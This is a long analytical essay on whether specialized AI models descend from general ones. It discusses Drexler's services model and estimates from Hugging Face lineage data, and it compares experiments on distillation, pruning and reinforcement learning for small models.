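But Drexler thought his abstract scheme still fitted well. "Generality facilitates specialization," he wrote. Developers can easily fine-tune or prompt a general model for a focused role, which makes it cheaper and more reliable in that role. Drexler had always described services by what they do, so two services can have separate jobs even if they run on the same weights. He also saw a precedent in his discussion of self-driving vehicles, whose developers pool the experience of many cars and spread the cost of learning over all of them. Fine-tuned general models extend this from many copies doing one job to many different jobs.

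This is a good defence of the services picture as a description of how companies use AI. It doesn't support the stricter plan, because in the revised account somebody has already built the general model.

### Whether the result is still an economy of services

Commenters on Barnett's essay disagreed most sharply over how unified AI had become. One critic thought GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's readers would have expected. Its copies all had the same memories, had much the same values apart from the influence of their prompts, and received every upgrade. Drexler had described services that people could combine as they combine products and businesses, but the critic saw three big labs with three big models.

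Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service whose copies did not plot or coordinate to achieve long-term goals. He added that a general model need not end the division of labour, since human assistants can also be highly general and human work is still divided into jobs. The two were partly counting different things, because the critic was counting independently developed models, of which there were few, while Barnett's point about assistants concerns roles, and one model can fill any number of those.

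Another commenter asked who would find uses for a general model. If the AI system itself chose which jobs to do, the result would resemble central planning more than a market in services. If the company that trained the model developed every product, it would need to be enormous to cover ten thousand uses. The company could also sell access and let other businesses build on the model, as OpenAI was already doing. This would keep the market, but the commenter worried that customers would set models to act autonomously, and that criminals might gain more from them than the banks and police trying to stop them. The commenter was still more optimistic about this arrangement than about everyone developing their own AI, because a central supplier can check what customers do. This is a safety argument against the stricter plan, which is itself justified by safety.

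Another objection was that Drexler's economy probably loses its intended protection if developers can quickly adapt a general model to almost any task. As the objector understood the scheme, existing services would always be slightly more sophisticated than anything a general AI could produce, so a rogue system would find little left to exploit and investors would have little reason to fund general AI. The objector thought this protection might be recoverable, though.

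The critic who saw only three big models said the world would look more like Drexler's forecast if different companies owned millions of different fine-tuned versions of the biggest language models. In 2023 the critic saw no sign that this would happen soon and offered to bet against it, but granted that something similar was happening with smaller models such as Llama and Falcon.

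## How many specialized models descend from general ones

Nobody knows what share of specialized models descend from general ones, but public records allow a rough estimate for models that developers share openly. About 30% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, have a record of the earlier model they were built from. Among the site's most popular models, roughly two-fifths or more of downloads are of modified versions of earlier models. Companies' private models are much harder to count. Many companies that use AI never build a specialized model because they write instructions for a general one instead.

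### Family trees on Hugging Face

In 2023, a commenter on Barnett's essay offered to bet that the world would not soon contain millions of fine-tuned versions of the biggest language models. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models for 2025, and *modelDNA* (2026) reports 2.9 million for July 2026. These totals don't settle the bet, because an upload may be an original model, a specialist, or a compressed copy of someone else's model.

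A developer who uploads a model can name its parent in a field called "base_model". In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these records for 1.86 million models and drew family trees from them. A child in these trees may be a fine-tuned version of its parent, a merge of several models, an *adapter* (a small set of extra weights trained to work with an unchanged base model), or a *quantized* copy (which stores the same weights less precisely to save memory).

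The trees contain 191,072 fine-tuning links, about one for every ten models. In 40,922 of these links, the parent was also a recorded fine-tune. Some trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) counted every model with a recorded parent, including adapters, quantized copies and merges. In August 2025 that was 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Those three types probably explain most of the gap between the two studies. Adapters belong in a count of specialists, since training one is a form of fine-tuning, but quantized copies don't. The share of uploads that developers adapted from a recorded parent by training is therefore probably between 10% and 30%.

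Counting compressed copies can greatly inflate a model's number of descendants. For example, Laufer and colleagues found 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 language model, spread over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized (compressed) copies and only five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

A fine-tuned child isn't necessarily a specialist either. The children in these trees do tend to cover fewer languages, since a base model usually supports many and its descendants one or a few. In 23% of the links, the child also had a different task category from its parent, and classification models tended to come later in a line of descent than text generators. But the categories are coarse. A tenancy-law chatbot and a general-purpose one both count as text generation, so readers can tell from the records that one model came from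 another, but not whether the result does a single job.

### Parents that nobody recorded

Developers can leave the field for a model's parent blank, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* cites a finding from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage. The 2025 paper relied on manual inspection of the largest families in its data to fill in missing entries, and Hugging Face once asked volunteers to help correct the records.

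A model with no recorded parent may have been trained from scratch, or its developer may not have filled in the field. Some evidence suggests that the second explanation is common for models that handle both images and text. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same data as Laufer and his co-authors and finds no recorded parent for about 60% of these models. It also notes that many of them reuse an existing language model as their text component, so a model with no recorded parent can still contain a large part of another model.

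Generally poor documentation probably accounts for many of the missing parent records. About a third of the 1.86 million models have no model card, the page where developers describe a model, and Laufer and his co-authors found that cards are missing far more often for models with no recorded relatives. If none of the models without a card has a recorded parent, about 44% of those with a card do.

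The true share across the whole site could be much higher than that. If 29% of the models with a blank field had a parent, descendants would make up half of all models. If three-quarters did, they would make up 82%. Tracing the origins of a random sample of models with blank fields would narrow the estimate, but nobody has done this.

Existing entries can also mislead. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes entries that list the parent as a generic name matching no page on the site, as a file path on the developer's own computer, or as the model itself. Merged models have several parents, and the paper keeps only the one with the most downloads so that each merge counts once. Choosing a different parent could put the same model in a different family.

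Comparing models' weights avoids some of these problems. *modelDNA* describes a tool that samples two models' weights and estimates the probability that the models are related. The tool's developers considered a false accusation of copying worse than a missed relationship, so a census using the tool would probably undercount descendants too, but it wouldn't depend on model makers' honesty.

### Counting downloads instead of uploads

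A count of uploads gives an abandoned student project the same weight as a model that thousands of companies use. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.7% of the models on Hugging Face had received at least one "like". Weighting each model by its downloads brings the count closer to actual use.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced which models descend from others using Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 97.6% of all downloads. They then took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, and hired people with a background in machine learning to research each one. The annotators read model cards, papers and code to find out whether a model had inherited its weights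 from another, so they didn't automatically class a model as original when the field for its parent model was blank.

These 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Models made by supervised fine-tuning received 21% of the sample's downloads, followed by those made by continued pretraining (more training of the original, broad kind) with 16% and quantization with 4%. If these categories don't overlap, derived models received at least 41% of the downloads, and including rarer methods such as merging would raise that share slightly. At least 7% of the downloads went to models that had been derived more than once.

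This is the best single estimate available because it doesn't rely on the optional field, but its sample includes only popular models. Many of these are general models, both original and derived, and a specialist trained to sort one company's tickets will never be among the 200 most downloaded models in any week. The other half of the downloads is spread over about 848,000 models whose origins nobody checked by hand, and most public specialists are probably among them.

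Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A widely used program for running language models automatically downloads a small, old model from Meta whenever its developers test the software, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues deal with this in some of their analyses by counting only downloads from a model's first year. Repackaging is harder to correct for. Three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Quantized models overall rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, so compressed copies would make up much more of the derived share today than the 4% for the whole period.

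A repository of open models can't show what people do with closed ones. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If a bank pays a provider to fine-tune a closed model for it, the result never appears on Hugging Face.

### The most common ancestors

Laufer and his co-authors found that FLUX.1-dev, which generates images from text, had more models derived directly from it than any other model. It is a doubtful example of a general model because it only generates images, though of many kinds. Much of the activity around image generators is hobbyists adding a particular artistic style, which has little to do with covering the economy's tasks.

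Among model families, Alibaba's Qwen has the most derivatives. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count from August 2026, which lists 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined, which puts Meta at about 58,000. FLUX.1-dev can still rank first among individual models because Laufer and his co-authors count each base model separately, and Qwen's descendants are divided among hundreds of models of different sizes and dates.

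Even for Qwen, the count varies widely by source. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in the same month that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, twice Hugging Face's figure. Alibaba's figure may include any model that mentions Qwen. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that in mid-2025 more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, but more than 200,000 carried a Qwen tag.

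Hugging Face's figures aren't fully consistent either. It reported 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day for the first seven months of 2026, or about 38,000 to 45,000 in total. That would account for all the growth since mid-2025 and leave none for the second half of 2025, so the counting rules probably changed in between. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account that publishes versions of other people's models prepared for fine-tuning. If a developer starts from Unsloth's copy of Qwen and names Unsloth as the parent, a count of direct parents will miss the link to Alibaba.

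Other trackers agree that Qwen leads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Qwen dominates adoption and that newer Chinese developers are far behind. This agreement is weak confirmation, since trackers tend to use the same data. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, relies mainly on Hugging Face's public data for downloads and derivatives.

Qwen has the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face, but these 151,448 models are only about 5% of the 2.9 million on the site. If 30% of the site's models still had a recorded parent in 2026, roughly one in six of those would descend from Qwen.

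Most of these ancestors are general models, but many are not frontier models. BERT, a Google language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, is among the most downloaded models of all time. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, according to Longpre and colleagues. The mean was much higher, about 20 billion, because a minority of users download enormous models. Kimi K2, a leading open model of that year, had a trillion parameters. Someone who fine-tunes a typical downloaded model therefore starts with one about 2,500 times smaller than the largest open models. The family trees can't show how much that small model learned from a large one.

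### Teachers that family trees leave out

A recorded parent shows where a model's weights came from, but not who wrote the training examples, who graded the answers, or which model's probabilities it learned to match. *Economies of Open Intelligence* likewise counts a model as derived only if it inherited weights. A model that started from random weights and learned everything from a larger model's text would therefore count as an original.

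Developers' technical reports fill part of this gap. Hugging Face's review of which recent models used distillation covers Gemma, Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The table adds the three pruned models already discussed, two from NVIDIA and one from Poland.

| Small models | How a larger model contributed | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Distillation after pretraining | A large instruction-tuned model |
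| Gemma 4 | Probably the same, judging from a similar training recipe | Not named |
| Smaller Qwen3 models | Distillation on text the student writes | A larger model |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models | Fine-tuning on synthetic data | DeepSeek-R1 |
| NVIDIA's pruned 4- and 8-billion-parameter models | Pruning, then distillation | The 15-billion-parameter original |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Pruning, then distillation | The larger Polish model it was cut from |

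The table can't show what percentage of specialized models descend from general ones, because it lists only models whose distillation or pruning someone has described. But it includes some of the most popular starting points for specialized models. A developer who fine-tunes a small Gemma 3 model for a single task will record Gemma 3 as the parent, and the recorded lineage will omit the large teacher that helped train every model in the Gemma 3 family.

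Developers work this way partly to save processor time. Hugging Face cites the Qwen3 team's estimate that distilling its small models took about a tenth of the processor time that reinforcement learning would have taken, and gave better results. The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student, though. NVIDIA used more than ten specialized teachers to train its flagship, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Hugging Face found that when models are trained this way, the teachers are usually the same size as the student.

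Counting only models labeled "distilled" would miss much of the dependence on teacher models. Longpre and colleagues found that distillation hadn't become more common among downloaded models, but that training on instructions and on feedback had. These methods often use a larger model to write the examples or judge the answers, though some of the feedback comes from people. In 2025, instruction tuning still accounted for only 6.5% of downloads, and training on feedback for 4.1%.

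Outsiders can look for machine-written text in training data if developers publish it, but fewer developers now do. The share of downloads going to models with public training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 and earlier to 39.8% in 2025. In 2025 another 43.1% went to models whose developers disclosed nothing about the data. Fully open models come with their training data, but that data can contain as much text from other models as a private dataset can.

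### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

Documents written for other purposes sometimes identify the teacher model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for a November 2026 report, which appeared in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents show that distillation from American models has spread from academic experiments to routine industrial use. Chinese companies have built software to automate it, and they employ people to prepare the training material.

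In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

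The example closest to a specialist is a smaller model, from February 2026, that coordinates several AI agents on programming problems. Researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write coordination plans and used them to help train the model.

Hugging Face would list the o1 project's model only as a derivative of Qwen. It would not show the model's American teacher, or GPT-4o's contribution to the smaller Qwen models that other developers build on. Some of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives, though nobody knows how many, therefore have at least one American model among their teachers, one or two steps back.

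A review like this can show that a practice exists and how people carry it out, but it can't measure how common it is. Reuters was looking for distillation, and its report gives no comparable set of Chinese models built without it. The figure of 300 counts documents, and one model may appear in several. Companies that collect an American model's answers against its provider's terms also have good reason not to publish a paper about it.

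A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a team can save a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. A policy package published by eight Chinese government agencies in January 2026 supports fine-tuning and distillation in manufacturing, though it doesn't tell companies to distill American models. If manufacturers follow that advice, many future specialized factory models will have a teacher model of some kind. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by whoever builds the stronger models.

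### What companies run

Public repositories and research papers are a poor guide to what companies use every day. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI agents in working products, surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 teams in detail. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without adjusting any weights.

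The summary doesn't make clear whether the 70% refers to the survey or to the 20 teams. If it refers to the teams, it means 14 of them. Even if the researchers had picked the teams at random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to 85%.

The survey's data on prompts are consistent with the 70% figure. Of 53 deployed agents, 34% used prompts written by hand, 45% used prompts that people had drafted with help from a language model, and only 9% used software that improves prompts automatically. In interviews, the teams said they preferred methods they could control and understand and that let them make changes quickly. A fine-tuned model takes longer to change than a prompt, which would give the same teams a reason to avoid fine-tuning.

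A company that prompts a general model for each request in a narrow job has no specialized model, and it needs the general model every day. A team that decides against fine-tuning therefore usually ends up more dependent on a general model than the developer of a fine-tuned ticket sorter would be.

Some of the remaining 30% of teams presumably fine-tune a general model, and others may do so for one part of a product while prompting for the rest, so that 30% isn't a count of independent specialists either. Belcak and his co-authors estimated that small specialized models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls in the agents they examined, so the low rate of fine-tuning probably reflects teams' limited time as much as what would work.

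Companies report varied origins for their specialized models. The models in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* and *TickIt* each learned from a language model's outputs. Cursor, which sells a tool for programmers, trains its Composer 2.5 coding model partly by self-distillation. That stage needs no separate teacher, but this doesn't settle where the model's original weights or earlier training data came from.

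Three accounts are too few to generalize from, and companies are more likely to write about new methods than old ones, though the old ones may matter more. Banks were scoring card payments for fraud, and shops were ranking products for each customer, long before anyone could download a language model. A fraud model can learn from the amounts, times and places of payments and a record of which past payments were fraudulent. It can do this without any English text in its training data, so a general language model would add little.

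These models barely appear in any of the counts. A survey of agents leaves out fraud models because they aren't agents, and no bank would upload one to a public website, where criminals could study it. Models for tabular data, the rows and columns in which such records are usually kept, received 0.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. That figure surely reflects what companies share more than what they use. Some scientific and game-playing systems are also largely missing from these figures.

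### Why no single percentage exists

How many specialized models descend from general ones depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose a company runs two models trained from scratch on its own records, one to detect fraud and one to rank products, which together make 10 million decisions a day. It also runs eight small text classifiers that its engineers fine-tuned from a general model, which together make 100,000 decisions a day. Its staff also use 30 tools that are just prompts for a large general model.

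Eight of the company's ten specialized models (80%) descend from a general one. Weighted by decisions, the share is about 1%, because the two older models make nearly all of them. If the 30 prompted tools count as specialized services, as they would in Drexler's scheme, then 38 of the 40 (95%) depend on a general model. All three figures are correct but measure slightly different things, and outsiders would need the company's internal records to calculate any of them.

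The uncertainty is even larger for a whole economy, because the public figures mix specialized models with general ones and mostly leave out teacher models. The evidence supports a narrower claim that developers who publish specialized text or image models very often start from somebody else's model. The recorded 30% is more likely too low than too high. There is no good count for models that work with a company's own numerical records.

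The evidence that specialized models descend from frontier models is weaker. Many of the most popular starting points are small, and some are years old. But several popular small models learned from much larger ones, and the Chinese projects show how a frontier model's answers can end up in a specialist several steps later. A full record of teachers as well as parents would show how often that happens, but not how well the specialists would have worked without those models. To find that out, developers would have to build the same specialist with and without them.

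## Experiments on whether a small model needs a general teacher

Several research groups have trained the same small model with and without help from a larger one. They mostly used mathematics problems, logic puzzles and text prediction, which a program can score. None built a tool that a company would run every day, such as a ticket sorter. The results suggest that a small model can fail to learn a hard skill from examples of that skill alone, and that a teacher usually improves it more than practice does for the same money. The teacher seldom has to be the strongest model available.

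### Learning a skill from narrow data alone

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a hard skill from training data that covers only that skill. They invented a task based on *parity*, which is whether a group of bits (0s and 1s) contains an odd or even number of 1s.

In a small version of the task, each example has two control bits and four task bits. The first control bit is a switch for the first two task bits, and the second control bit is a switch for the last two. The network has to give the parity of all the task bits whose switch is on. If the task bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the right answers are:

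| Control bits | Task bits that count | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | even |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | odd |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | odd |

A network that can solve the first two rows can solve the third by combining its answers, since an even number plus an odd number is odd. But an individual example doesn't show which task bits go with which switch, so the network must learn this during training.

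The real experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with each control bit tied to four of the task bits. The answer to a simple subtask depends on 4 of the 64 task bits, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways. When all four control bits are on, the answer depends on 16 task bits, which can be chosen in about 490 trillion ways. Because the answer is a parity, a network that uses only 15 of the right 16 bits is correct half the time, which is no better than guessing.

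When the training data mixed the four simple subtasks with the composite one, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and those 27 typically needed no more than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples. Only a fifth of the mixed data was composite, so the networks trained only on the composite task saw five times as many examples of it in the same amount of data.

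The successful networks likely compute the four simple parities in one layer and combine them in the next. If so, networks with a single hidden layer should do worse, and they did. Of these, 19 of 40 learned the composite task, and they took longer. When the researchers widened the hidden layer to match the parameter count of the deeper networks, only 16 of 40 succeeded, so extra neurons didn't make up for the missing layer.

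This is strong evidence that narrow data can fail where broader data succeeds, but the broader data here contained only the target skill and its four components. Every successful network started from random weights and had no teacher. A developer who knew which simpler skills a job was built from could therefore train a specialist on only those skills.

Michaud and his co-authors could do this because they had designed the task. Nobody has a list of the simpler skills that go into drafting a contract, but training on an enormous range of text can cover most of them without anyone having to name them. That is an argument for broad pretraining, though the experiment doesn't show how broad it has to be. In Barnett's cost model, the result is a reason to expect that separately training a model on a task built from many others will be expensive, but it doesn't provide a figure for any real task.

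The paper calls the task fairly contrived and says it is unclear whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. It also notes that developers can train many narrow models on data from one field, and that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

### Cutting a Python model out of a general one

The same paper includes a more realistic test, predicting the next token in Python files. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and retrained the remaining network on Python code. They also trained new networks from random weights, some on the Python files alone and others by distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given network size and amount of Python data, pruning gave by far the best predictions, though the researchers describe this finding as tentative.

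They had seen a similar pattern with handwritten digits. Starting from a network that could read all ten digits, they tried to make a small one that read only even digits, with 97% accuracy as the target. Pruning needed less data than distillation or training from scratch, and only pruning could reliably get the network below 25 hidden neurons.

The Python comparison shows how useful it is to start from a general model that somebody else has paid to train. It counts the Python data used after pruning but not the text Meta had already used to train Llama. The networks that started from random weights each got one processor for one to three days, with settings the authors think were probably suboptimal. The distilled networks had a further disadvantage, because earlier work cited in the paper found that distillation works much better when the student is already pretrained. A developer with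 a small budget and a free copy of Llama should clearly prune it, but the experiment can't show how good a Python model trained from scratch would be with a much larger budget.

The researchers then tested whether it mattered which parts of Llama they removed. They estimated how much each component contributed to predicting Python, then compared deleting the least important components with deleting components at random. Choosing by importance worked better at first, but the advantage disappeared after some retraining. In one pair of runs, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. By the time the network pruned by importance had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

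If Llama kept its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons, random deletion should have destroyed much more of it. The authors conclude that the relevant features are spread through the network, or at least that their method couldn't find a Python part. The method may partly explain this result, because its estimates correlated well with the measured effect of deleting neurons (0.80) but hardly at all with the effect of deleting channels between layers (0.05). Some of the careful pruning was therefore probably close to random.

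Skills that are spread out are also hard to remove. The researchers trained parity networks on two unrelated composite tasks and pruned them to keep only one. In some networks, a little retraining partly restored the other skill. Extra training that pushed whole neurons towards zero before pruning could prevent this. The researchers tested the pruned Llama models only on Python, so it is unclear what else those models could still do. Leftover skills matter a great deal to someone who wants a narrow model for safety, but not to a company that just wants a cheap Python model.

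Michaud and his co-authors think the prospects for strong narrow AI depend on why general models are so capable. If a general model has learned many separate, task-specific procedures, developers should be able to move the relevant ones into a specialist model. If its ability instead comes from a single algorithm, an equally strong narrow system could be hard to make at all. Random pruning doesn't show which explanation is right, because a separate procedure can still be spread over many neurons.

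### Practice instead of a teacher

A model can also improve without a teacher by practising. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained a base model of 671 billion parameters this way, with no worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

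DeepSeek then tested whether reinforcement learning would work as well for a smaller model. It trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned copy did better on every test.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a related comparison using Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model. Both versions started from a checkpoint already trained on larger models' answers. One was then trained by reinforcement learning and the other by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote answers and a larger Qwen3 model scored them. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved. AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

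| Test | DeepSeek 32B, practice | DeepSeek 32B, teacher | Qwen3 8B, practice | Qwen3 8B, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 52.9 | 60.3 |

Qwen3's distillation took 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, that is about $3,600 versus $36,000. These hours can't include training the teachers, which had 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. Alibaba later used the same two-phase distillation for its small models that handle images, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

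Neither experiment tests whether a small model can be built without any general model. Both of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter models started from a general base, so the comparison removes the teacher but keeps the inherited weights. Qwen3's comparison removes even less, because the version trained by reinforcement learning had already learned from a teacher. It shows which way of continuing takes less compute after that, which is the practical question for a company that has both a suitable base model and access to a teacher.

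The teachers got much of their own skill from reinforcement learning. Qwen3's flagship improved from 70.1% to 85.1% on the 2024 AIME in 170 steps of this training, using only 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Its developers had already used older models to prepare it, with Qwen2.5-72B filtering the training questions and QwQ-32B writing candidate solutions. Alibaba found it more efficient to do most of the reinforcement learning in a few large models and then train smaller models on their outputs.

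A model's size seems to affect whether it benefits from reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, they didn't improve meaningfully on AIME and began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. In a separate experiment, though, Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B before OpenAI launched the first reasoning model, so its training data couldn't have included reasoning traces from one. Qwen2-Math-7B probably improved when the other small models didn't because it already specialized in mathematics.

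### Later comparisons of practice and teaching

Most later comparisons favour the teacher, though the margins vary widely. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on fewer than 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to old AIME problems. The resulting model beat three leading models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, typically on tens of thousands of selected problems. About 15% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions were wrong, and the researchers did not try to remove them.

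*Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a result from the French company Mistral in which having a teacher made much less difference than it did for DeepSeek. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 with a teacher and 58.91 with practice alone, a gap of 1.8 points. DeepSeek's averages were 71.55 and 58.45, a gap of 13.1 points. The paper calls distillation necessary for strong performance at smaller scales, but Mistral's result only weakly supports that claim.

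Reinforcement learning and learning from a teacher may also improve a model in different ways. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave 7-billion-parameter models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The model distilled from a teacher consistently solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. The paper argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while a teacher can add methods the model didn't have.

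The Qwen3 team reports the same pattern. With 64 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning left the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME unchanged at 90.0% and 83.3%, while distillation raised them to 93.3% and 86.7%. But each exam has only 30 problems, so the gain was one problem on each.

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B started at 10% on the 2024 AIME. A new form of distillation with an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised its score above 41% within 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning instead raised it to about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240.

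At least one result favors reinforcement learning over distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DAPO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests and outperformed a distilled version of the same base model. In the 2025 comparison, however, DAPO was one of the three models that did worse than a model trained on fewer than 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Which method does better therefore depends on the tests and on how well each model was trained.

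A company needs a way to check the answers just as much. DeepSeek found that its approach depended heavily on a reliable reward, and that language models used as checkers worked best on short answers with a known solution. Many business tasks, such as drafting a reply to an angry customer, have no such solution. For broader training, the Qwen3 team used Qwen2.5-72B to score answers against a reference, and DeepSeek used its general model DeepSeek-V3 to compare responses, producing 66,000 pairs for training a reward model. A developer who replaces the teacher's written answers with practice may still need a general model as a judge.

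DeepSeek says that models trained on good answers from a teacher model consistently outperformed models trained directly on human-written data. People might still be able to write equally useful worked solutions if they were paid to write enough of them in the right form, but that would be slow for a task that needs hundreds of thousands of examples.

### When a teacher is worth its cost

The largest controlled study of teacher strength comes mainly from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured loss, the error in predicting unseen text, and fitted a formula to the results. In abbreviated form it is:

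L_S = L_T + h · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The factor h depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the same student would reach if trained without a teacher. h grows as the teacher gets better relative to the student.

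A better teacher therefore lowers L_T, which helps the student, but raises the copying error h, because a better teacher is harder to copy. At first the benefit is larger, but past a certain point the copying error grows faster than the teacher improves, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, and the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

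If a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training when the amount of training text is modest. With enough text, ordinary training catches up and then overtakes distillation, though larger students need more text to reach that point. If a developer must also train the teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is always the better use of the same computation. Training a new teacher can be worthwhile if it will serve many students or be useful as a product itself. A shared general model was cheaper in Barnett's example for the same reason.

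These results count against the strongest form of the parasitism charge, because a small language model with enough data can reach the same loss without a teacher. The teacher saves effort but is not essential. But Busbridge and colleagues studied the prediction of general English text, which is abundant. A firm that wants to classify a rare type of insurance claim may have only a few thousand examples and no way to collect a thousand times more. A teacher probably helps most in cases like this, although extending the formula from web text to insurance claims is a guess.

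In the Apple experiments, too, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student when the compute for training and running the teacher was counted. A larger teacher would have needed too much compute to process all the student's training text. This finding applies mainly to developers who distil during pretraining, because a customer who buys a few thousand answers from a provider has much less reason to choose a smaller teacher.

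*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that weaker teachers can improve stronger students during pretraining. When there was a lot of training text, teachers of the student's own size did better than larger ones. Among large teachers, those trained on less text did better than those trained on more. A stronger teacher is evidently not necessary at every stage of training, although *Scale or Reason?* and other papers on reasoning assume one.

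### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models don't consistently benefit from training on long reasoning traces or on traces from large teachers. They often learned more from shorter traces and smaller teachers. The problem was worse for base models than for models already trained to follow instructions, and milder for models that specialized in mathematics. A strong teacher is therefore probably more useful when the small model has already been trained in the field.

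*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this for a simple classifier. A small student can learn a piece of the teacher's knowledge only if the training examples reveal it and the student can represent it. A stronger teacher may have more to teach, but the student may be unable to represent some of the extra knowledge. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a natural remedy, starting with a weak teacher and moving to stronger ones as the student improves. *DOPD* (2026) notes that researchers have reported the same difficulty in on-policy distillation.

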